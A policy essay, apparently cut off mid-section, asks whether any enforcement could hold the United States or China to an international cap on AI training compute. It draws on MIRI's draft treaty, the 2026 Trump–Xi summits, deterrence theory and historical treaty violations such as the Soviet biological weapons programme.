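# Whether any enforcement can bind a great power that violates AI compute limits

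## Compute limits and where the United States and China stand on them

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers have proposed such limits to slow or halt work on the most powerful systems, much as arms control treaties cap missiles and warheads. No compute limit between states is in force as of December 2026. The value of one would depend mostly on the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based, and on whether anything could make either country comply after a violation. Enforcement here means what other parties do, once they know of a violation, to stop it, punish it or restore compliance. Detecting violations is a separate problem, called verification.

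An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. A computer runs text, images or practice problems through the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many times. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An inspector would estimate a run's total by multiplying the number of chips, the peak operations per second of each chip, the fraction of that peak the chips reach, and the running time in seconds. The H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Ten thousand H100s at half speed would perform 5 × 10^18 operations per second,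 or about 4 × 10^23 in a day.

Compute limits apply to training because frontier training needs hardware that is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a frontier run needs thousands of specialised and expensive chips. Those chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to do so. Algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy. A limit on training also leaves people free to keep using existing models, which is known as inference.

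### The MIRI draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff believe that a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft treaty is meant to prevent this, so its limits are strict. A government less worried about superintelligence would set higher limits, but the draft is complete enough to show what a state would be agreeing to. The table gives its main thresholds, including one on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant or problem-solver.

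| Activity | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About two weeks on 16 H100s at half speed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | The upper end would take 16 H100s about four years |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24 |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | A tenth of the main ceiling |
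| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities | 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 |

The cluster rule and the FLOP rules work together. Anyone may own up to sixteen H100s without inspection, because a cluster that size would need years to reach the FLOP ceiling. Larger clusters must be in facilities where inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

The ceiling is well below the compute developers already use. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. A state that signed would therefore be giving up something its companies already do, which is a greater demand than restraint about a future weapon. Each party also agrees not to train above the ceiling or permit such training within its jurisdiction, so the United States could violate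 the agreement simply by failing to stop a private firm.

FLOP measure capability only roughly. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing yields a more capable model, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous one. They therefore propose a low ceiling, a procedure for changing it, and restrictions on research that would make training much more efficient. Each of these gives a great power something else to dispute. A run of 10^25 FLOP is a clear breach, but two governments could disagree in good faith for months about whether a particular paper on training methods counts as forbidden research.

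A cluster of 100,000 H100s at half speed would pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and would take between seven and eight months to reach 10^27, a thousand times the ceiling. Other states might therefore have anywhere from hours to most of a year to respond, depending on how far above the ceiling the danger begins.

### Why everything turns on two states

The case for centring compute limits on the United States and China starts with how soon other developers would catch up if one or both stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody policed the rest of the world, they expect the next closest developer to take perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but the difference between them is large enough to support the argument.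 A limit that either country stayed out of would be close to worthless within a year, while one that both kept would leave time to deal with everyone else.

The draft offers a plausible way to enforce limits on countries other than the United States and China. A coalition led by those two could offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if that failed. This depends on both leaders being willing. It would be much less effective if one of them were the violator, because great powers have features that weaken each of the usual forms of pressure.

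The United Nations Security Council is the only body that can order all states to impose sanctions or can authorise force. It imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. The United States and China are both permanent members, and either can defeat a resolution by voting against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The MIRI draft still lists an appeal to the Council as one of the responses.

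Using force against either country would risk retaliation, because both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. An air raid on a data centre in a small state is a grave act, but the same raid on Chinese or American soil would risk nuclear war, so a threat to carry it out is harder to believe.

The United States has the world's largest economy, and China has the second-largest (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*). A government that put economic pressure on either by cutting off trade would also hurt its own firms and consumers, and many governments could not afford to try.

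The two countries differ most in chip supply. None of the three companies in the supply chain is on the Chinese mainland, and Washington already restricts what Nvidia may sell there. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China's own chip industry as "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent has an interest in that assessment, but the United States can clearly threaten to withhold chips from China, and China cannot threaten American chip supply in the same way. China does have leverage elsewhere, notably in rare earths.

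If inspectors or an intelligence service establish that one of these two states has broken a compute limit, any response would in practice have to come mainly from the other. The agreement's institutions would give little help if they followed the MIRI model, in which an Executive Council confirms violations. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and its decisions must be unanimous, so the accused state would apparently have a vote on its own case.

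### The 2026 summits

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. AI came up each time, but they did not agree on any limit to its development.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May opened discussion of an AI safety protocol. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributed part of the momentum for this discussion to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release the company had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later worried that American firms would hold powerful cyber tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to agree on misuse and crisis communication, but also expected Beijing to speed up its own work on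 AI agents, which it regards as a chance to leap ahead.

Xi's return visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the year's first joint AI arrangements. The two governments agreed to a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The arrangements are seventh on the list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The White House published matching terms under Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence" or SI. Neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In mid-November, public statements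 still did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Trump had ruled out anything stronger beforehand. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he said of AI on 24 September, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China's position was the same. Xi was warmer, calling at the summit for AI to remain "always under human control", but the phrase doesn't commit China to anything specific. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University attributes the thin result to both governments wanting to avoid a catastrophe but also having declared AI central to global competition. Trump had stressed that competition a few weeks earlier,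 telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In an NBC interview after the meeting, Trump said that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but, on what minimum meant, said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Yet in a speech to the APEC leaders the same day, Trump acknowledged "bad elements" in the technology that need careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

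The two presidents reached one more specific understanding in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit the size of training runs, so a state could train the largest model in the world and still comply fully. It is also unclear what would count as a violation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

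The United States and China are still early on the path to a treaty that MIRI sketches. It begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, along with domestic tracking of chips. Next come secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The two governments then negotiate verifiable limits, test inspection methods together and write the results into an agreement. The September incident channel covers part of the second stage. Washington and Beijing have announced no exchange of information about training runs, and Trump's statements in September and November suggest little interest in the later stages.

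The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither country is subject to a compute limit, so the evidence on what could hold them to one has to come from older agreements that great powers broke, and from the sanctions and export controls that governments have already used against those powers.

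## What it takes for enforcement to bind a state

In 1960 the debate about arms control was mostly about detecting violations. Fred Iklé, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought this left out the more important half of the problem. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider public in January 1961 with "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote there that a government planning to cheat will go ahead despite a very good inspection system if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

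*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts the weaknesses Iklé found in most of the possible responses to a violation. Iklé argued that world opinion would do little, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. The injured government would also find sanctions hard to keep up, since it would usually have other business with the violator that seemed more promising than protesting a past violation.

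That left military measures. The injured state could restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, for example by building the weapons it had given up. Iklé expected this to deter poorly, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and, if caught, is no worse off than if nobody had signed. He summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The injured state could instead rearm enough to leave the violator worse off than before. That should deter better, but the injured state would have to spend more on defence and face a more intense arms race.

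For a compute limit, restoring the balance would mean resuming large training runs. If China secretly broke a limit and the United States responded by no longer observing it either, China would be back in the race it was in before the agreement, with a head start equal to the time the violation went unnoticed. To leave China worse off, the United States would also have to take away something else, such as chips, trade or security.

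Roberts, writing forty years after Iklé, thought governments had built many of the institutions that were missing in 1961. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with inspectors or standing commissions, and the Security Council had become the last resort for cases such as Iraq. These institutions are of little use when the violator is a major power.

Roberts also pointed out that evidence can satisfy one government and leave others unmoved. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the Yellow Rain allegations), but failed to persuade many friendly governments. A private conclusion inside one intelligence service is therefore a weak form of detection, because other governments need evidence they are willing to act on.

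### Deterrence, compellence and force

Enforcement happens after a violation, but the prospect of it can discourage one. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling used "deterrence" for threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something. He coined "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something, or stop something it is already doing. Demanding that a state not begin a training run is deterrence, and demanding that it shut down a run already underway is compellence.

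Schelling thought compelling a state was usually harder than deterring it. A state that deters can set up its threat and wait, but a state that compels generally has to start hurting the opponent and continue until the opponent gives way, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself tolerate for that long. It also has to set a deadline, since the opponent can otherwise ignore the demand indefinitely. And it has to say how much would be enough, because "go back" is less clear than "stay where you are" unless it specifies how far. Finally, the opponent has to believe that giving way will end the pressure and not invite a further demand.

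The record seems to support Schelling. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. That average covers all kinds of targets, and there is little reason to expect a better rate against a state as strong as China or the United States.

With AI, compellence has a chance only while the training run is going on. Inspectors could check whether a data centre had stopped a run, but once the run had finished, they could not confirm that the violator had given up the weights, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

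Some measures do not depend on the opponent's decision. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that a strong enough country can repel, seize, disarm or deny access by force, without bargaining. Destroying a data centre would be an example. A chip cutoff so complete that the other side could never assemble a large cluster would have much the same effect without violence.

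People who ask whether a treaty "binds" a state may mean any of three things:

- **Violation is impossible.** The state lacks the chips or the working data centre, so it cannot do the training run whatever its leaders want.
- **Violation is a losing choice.** The state could do the run, but its leaders expect to end up worse off than if they had kept the limit.
- **Violation is costly.** The leaders expect to pay for the run and do it anyway, because they value the result more than the price.

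A penalty does not bind a government that is willing to accept it, however severe it looks to the governments imposing it, though it may still delay a violation or make the next one less attractive. Making violation impossible would be the most secure form of enforcement, but against a great power it probably wouldn't last. A state with China's resources can work on its own chips for as long as others refuse to sell to it, and it can rebuild a bombed data centre somewhere harder to reach. To bind the United States or China for a decade or more, enforcement would have to make violating the limit worse for them than complying.

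### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue that no outside party could force either country to keep a compute limit. The argument has four premises:

1. No authority stands above a great power.
2. Governments that punish a great power hurt themselves as well, so they may not act.
3. A great power can retaliate against whoever punishes it.
4. The prize from advanced AI may be larger than any penalty.

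The sceptic concludes that a limit would rest only on deterrence and self-interest, so each state would keep it only as long as it feared the other's response or preferred restraint anyway. But successful deterrence does make violation a losing choice. The sceptic has therefore ruled out enforcement by an authority above states, but left open whether a rival state could enforce the limit.

The United States has already tested the premise that no higher authority stands above states. In the early 1980s it armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985, after losing an argument over whether the court could hear the case. On 27 June 1986 the court decided by twelve votes to three that the United States had breached its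 obligation not to intervene in another state's affairs. It also ruled against the United States over direct attacks on Nicaraguan territory in 1983 and 1984, including two on Puerto Sandino.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to give effect to the judgment. After the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, a draft resolution that autumn called for "full and immediate compliance". Its sponsors objected in the text that the United States had continued to finance military activities against Nicaragua after the ruling. The draft contained no sanctions and asked only that the Secretary-General keep the council informed. The United States still vetoed it, according to the *S/18428* entry by Security Council Report, a New York organisation that follows the council. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government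 on better terms with Washington dropped the case.

Nicaragua v. United States is only one case, but it is close to what a compute dispute would look like. The United States lost at the International Court of Justice, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that merely called on it to comply. Complaints under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also go to the Security Council, so a permanent member accused of a violation could do the same. The US Congress did interrupt the contra programme by cutting off military aid in 1984, though it restored the aid in 1986. American domestic law may therefore hold Washington to a limit in a way that no international body can, but China's legislature is unlikely to constrain Beijing in the same way.

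The cost of punishing a great power and the fear of retaliation do not always prevent enforcement. In June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and according to Schelling, the threat worked. In 1956, as Biddle recounts, President Dwight Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. Britain and France had vetoes as permanent members of the Security Council, but these did not save the operation.

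The French army in 1945 depended entirely on American supplies, and Britain badly needed American financial help during the 1956 Suez crisis. Neither could do much to the United States in return. China and the United States depend on each other, and each can retaliate. Suez is therefore better evidence that dependence gives a state leverage than that the United States could coerce China.

Biddle argues that the will to gain or hold a stake usually matters more than raw power. His example is North Vietnam, which fought until victory required more sacrifice than the United States would accept. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examined four violations, from Germany's breaches of the Versailles treaty to North Korea's nuclear programme. One question in each case was whether the violator and the enforcers differed in their stakes and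 resolve. A government convinced that its future depends on leading in AI would put up with a great deal of pressure.

The likely punisher would care just as much, though, which is the best reply to the premise that punishers may not act. Roberts observes that states tend to leave enforcement to others when a violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments, for example, showed little interest in making North Korea comply with its nuclear obligations. A huge Chinese training run would threaten the United States directly, and an American one would threaten China, so neither could leave the response to someone else.

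A violator can still make the other side hesitate by moving in steps too small to seem worth a quarrel, which Schelling called salami tactics. A state under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP might train a model with 1.2 × 10^24 and blame a counting error, then train another with twice as much. Schelling noted that a reputation for sometimes overreacting can discourage this, but acquiring one is dangerous between nuclear-armed rivals.

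### When a threat deters

The remaining premise, that the gain from a violation may exceed any penalty, is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Let G be what a state expects to gain from a violation if no one responds, and let C be the penalty. Let p be the chance that others detect the violation with evidence they are willing to act on, and r the chance that they then carry out the response. Let q be the chance that the response stops the project, so that the violator also loses the gain.

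A violator starts with an expected G. With probability p·r the response comes, and the violator then pays C and, with probability q, loses G too. On average it ends up with

G − p·r·(C + q·G)

If keeping the limit counts as zero, the state has no reason to violate when

p·r·(C + q·G) ≥ G

Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 60, and others detect nine out of ten violations (p = 0.9). The table gives the average loss if the response is certain, and how likely the response must be to deter a violation.

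| Chance that the response stops the project (q) | Average loss if the response is certain (r = 1) | Chance of a response needed to deter (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | No value is enough |
| 0.2 | 72 | No value is enough |
| 0.5 | 99 | No value is enough |
| 0.8 | 126 | About 0.8 or more |
| 1 | 144 | About 0.7 or more |

If the response has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project, the violator loses 72 on average to gain 100, so even a response it is certain will come does not deter it. If the response has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, the threat works as long as the violator thinks there is at least about a four-in-five chance that the others will carry it out. With this penalty, no response deters a violator that thinks the chance of the others carrying it out is below about 70 per cent.

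These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but some consequences of the condition hold whatever the numbers are. If C is zero and q is one, the response takes away the gain and does nothing more. The condition then becomes p·r ≥ 1, so detection and response must both be certain. This is Iklé's objection to merely restoring the balance.

Dividing both sides by G gives p·r·(C/G + q) ≥ 1, so the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the gain. If the gain in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, a penalty of 60 would add almost nothing, and no response could deter at any value of q in the table. The sceptic is therefore right that a large enough gain defeats any fixed penalty. A high chance of stopping the project still deters as the gain grows, because the state loses more if the project is stopped. But it cannot deter alone. Even at q = 0.8 and with a certain response,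 the penalty in the example would have to be at least 31 per cent of the gain.

The values that matter are the violator's own estimates. A government may be fully determined to respond and still fail to deter a rival that estimates r at one half. The condition also assumes that leaders weigh outcomes by their probability. Deterring a leader who would accept almost any risk to avoid falling behind would take a much stronger threat, while a very weak threat might deter one who feared a nuclear crisis above all.

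Too many accusations can also weaken deterrence. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, worked this out at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They scored a state's possible outcomes from 0, for a false accusation, to 1, for cheating that nobody challenges. V2 is the score for cheating that the inspectors do challenge, and V3 the score for compliance that they accept. If x is the chance that the inspectors respond to real cheating and y the chance that they leave an honest state alone, the state will comply when

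x(1 − V2) + y·V3 > 1

With V2 at 0.2, V3 at 0.7, and a 0.9 chance each of catching a cheater and of clearing an honest state, the sum is 1.35 and the state complies. If inspectors become so suspicious that they catch 99 per cent of cheating but wrongly accuse an honest state 80 per cent of the time, the sum falls to 0.93. Cheating then becomes the better choice, because the state gains little from being honest. If inspectors never make false accusations, the condition is the same as the simpler one with p, r, q, C and G.

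Inspectors of a compute limit could easily mistake a busy but compliant data centre for a violator, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones. Lippitz and Strait advise trading off false accusations against missed violations, and point out that only a better verification system can reduce both at once.

### Breakout time

The chance of stopping a project depends above all on how long the project takes. Breakout time is the period from the start of a violation to the point where nobody can undo the violator's gain. For a large training run, that point comes no later than the end of the run, when the violator can copy the weights and hide them.

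Consider a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips. At 2025 prices it would cost roughly $3 billion, which either government could afford. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak of 10^15 operations per second, a little more cautious than assuming half speed, the cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 in a day. It passes the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours and reaches 10^27 in about 290 days.

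| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years | About 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

These times assume that the cluster already exists and has power, and that all its chips work on one run without interruption. A state would need months or years to build a secret cluster, while a state that openly left the agreement could use data centres it already had. The figures also treat total FLOP as the measure of danger, so better algorithms would shorten the real breakout time. Finally, the figures assume that small clusters can't pool their work. If small clusters could, 6,250 groups of sixteen chips would match the 100,000-chip cluster.

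To stop a run, other governments have to notice it, agree on what it is, and choose and carry out a response, which then has to take effect. If this takes longer than the run, q is zero however severe the response is. In the worked example, if a response were certain, the penalty would then have to be at least 111 to deter a violation worth 100. If the response were only half as likely, the penalty would have to be at least 222.

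The low ceiling in the MIRI draft makes more sense given the warning time it would provide. If danger began only at 10^27 FLOP, a violator with 100,000 chips would breach the ceiling on the first day of a training run, and other states would have nearly the whole run as warning. A ceiling just below the dangerous scale would give them almost none.

Limits on cluster size would also help, as long as the parties put them in place before any violation. A state whose largest cluster had 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP unless it first joined several clusters together, and inspectors might detect that.

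Breakout time also creates a hard choice between safe responses and fast ones. Schelling compared a blockade to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. The pressure takes time to build, but it gives the other side no single act of violence to answer. A refusal to sell chips works the same way, and at first it does nothing to a cluster that already has its chips. The fastest way to stop such a cluster is to attack it, which is also the response most likely to start a war. Slow pressure has some chance of stopping a run that takes 290 days, but very little chance of stopping a million-chip cluster that needs only 29.

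### Whether states need enforcement at all

Some scholars think this emphasis on threats is mistaken, because states mostly keep their agreements without being threatened. In *On Compliance*, the best-known statement of this view, Chayes and Chayes (1993) concede that nobody can measure how far states comply with treaties in general. They assume that states tend to comply, and give three reasons to find this assumption plausible.

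Chayes and Chayes give three reasons why states usually comply with treaties. Governments have limited time, and it is easier for officials to follow an existing rule than to reassess it every week. States also bargain for years over a treaty, both at home and with each other, so the result usually suits them. Finally, states feel obliged to keep their agreements. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. They see sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and prefer to improve transparency and the handling of disputes.

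One of their arguments works even for readers who care only about consequences. Without the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, they write, a Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited American reaction, such as an American system. Building the same system in violation of the treaty would have brought hostility "across the board" and endangered cooperation for years. Signing a treaty therefore raises C in the deterrence condition. A signed compute limit would presumably also raise C, since breaking it would put a state's other dealings with its rival at risk.

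Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as a road remains safe when most drivers go ten miles an hour over the limit. They expect security treaties to demand more, but they point out that the United States tolerated a long list of alleged Soviet violations, including a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, because none threatened the basic bargain. The same tolerance would suit smaller breaches of a compute limit, such as late reports or a training run slightly over the ceiling. Tolerating a run a thousand times over the ceiling would be reckless, since a single one might decide the contest.

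The main reply to Chayes and Chayes is that states comply so well because they choose easy treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares their reasoning to that of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that those orchestras have switched to easier music.

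Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating and the more punishment it takes to prevent cheating. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but a cut of more than about 37 per cent would collapse even if the punishment lasted for ever.

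Their historical cases fit the pattern fairly well. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither agreement required much of its parties, so neither needed much enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

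World trade moved in the opposite direction, with rules and penalties growing stricter together. Under the old trade agreement, a government accused of breaking the rules could veto a finding against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, set up in 1995, made retaliation automatic unless every member voted to stop it. The MIRI draft is as ambitious as the WTO system, but it requires unanimous decisions from a council that includes the accused, which could therefore block them as it could under the old agreement.

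The deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War challenge the argument of Downs and colleagues. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty cut warheads by about 40 per cent, both without enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have made similar cuts anyway. This is plausible but convenient, since it turns the best counterexamples into treaties that demanded little. The lack of written penalties may also matter less than it appears. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits the same paper with showing that the expectation of punishment after any dramatic breach helped to hold some US–Soviet agreements together.

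A strict compute limit would require about as much change in behavior as agreements ever do, since it would forbid training that companies already carry out. States' good record of complying with ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China would keep such a limit without enforcement. They would probably comply with a limit set far above anything developers planned, but it would not slow any developer down.

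How much enforcement a strict limit would need depends on G, the gain the two governments believe they would get by breaking it. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to think that a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, G would be small or even negative. Chayes and Chayes's cooperative account would then be fairly accurate, and each side would mainly need reassurance about the other. If leaders go on believing that whoever leads in AI will dominate the century, G is enormous, and only a response likely to stop a training run in time could hold them to the limit.

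## Secret violation: Biopreparat and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union secretly broke two arms control treaties. It developed biological weapons in institutes presented as civilian, and it built a radar in Siberia where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and by 1990 Soviet workers were taking it down. A defector exposed the biological weapons programme in 1989, but work continued into 1992, and the main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners long after that. The same Soviet leaders faced the same accusers in both cases, so comparing the two gives some idea of what a response can achieve once a violation is detected.

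### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons.

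A government that suspects another of cheating has two options under the convention. Article V lets it ask for consultations, either directly or at a meeting of the parties. Article VI lets it complain to the Security Council, which may open an investigation that every party has promised to cooperate with. Moscow could veto any investigation of itself, and no government ever lodged an Article VI complaint against the Soviet Union. Russia was the first state to use the article, in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia requested.

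### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme around the time it accepted the ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to bring genetic engineering to a country where Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. He probably thought the leadership would fund it only for weapons. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

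Their case was easier to make because Soviet officials distrusted Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later recalled compulsory KGB briefings about a continuing American programme. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to send Moscow false reports of such a programme, until Washington stopped them in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that this deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But officials in Moscow who doubted the American threat would have struggled to disprove it. A compute limit without inspections would have the same weakness, since each government could persuade itself that the other was cheating.

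The programme's civilian front was an organisation called Biopreparat. It reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff but looked like part of the Soviet Union's large industry that used microbes to make drugs, food supplements and protein. The disguise was good because the equipment is the same. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Zilinskas writes that the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. This secrecy meant that the weapons could not deter anyone.

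Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents as weapons.

Estimates of the workforce differ by a factor of about two. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a total of about 70,000 from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, including some 40,000 at Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 25,000 to 32,000 people, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in who is counted. Only about 9,000 of Alibek's 40,000 were scientists and engineers, and roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes. Even by the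 lowest estimate, tens of thousands of people worked in the system for years before a senior insider told the West about it.

### Sverdlovsk and the first defector

The outside world got one large clue in April and May 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone at a military plant there had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet officials counted 96 cases and 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

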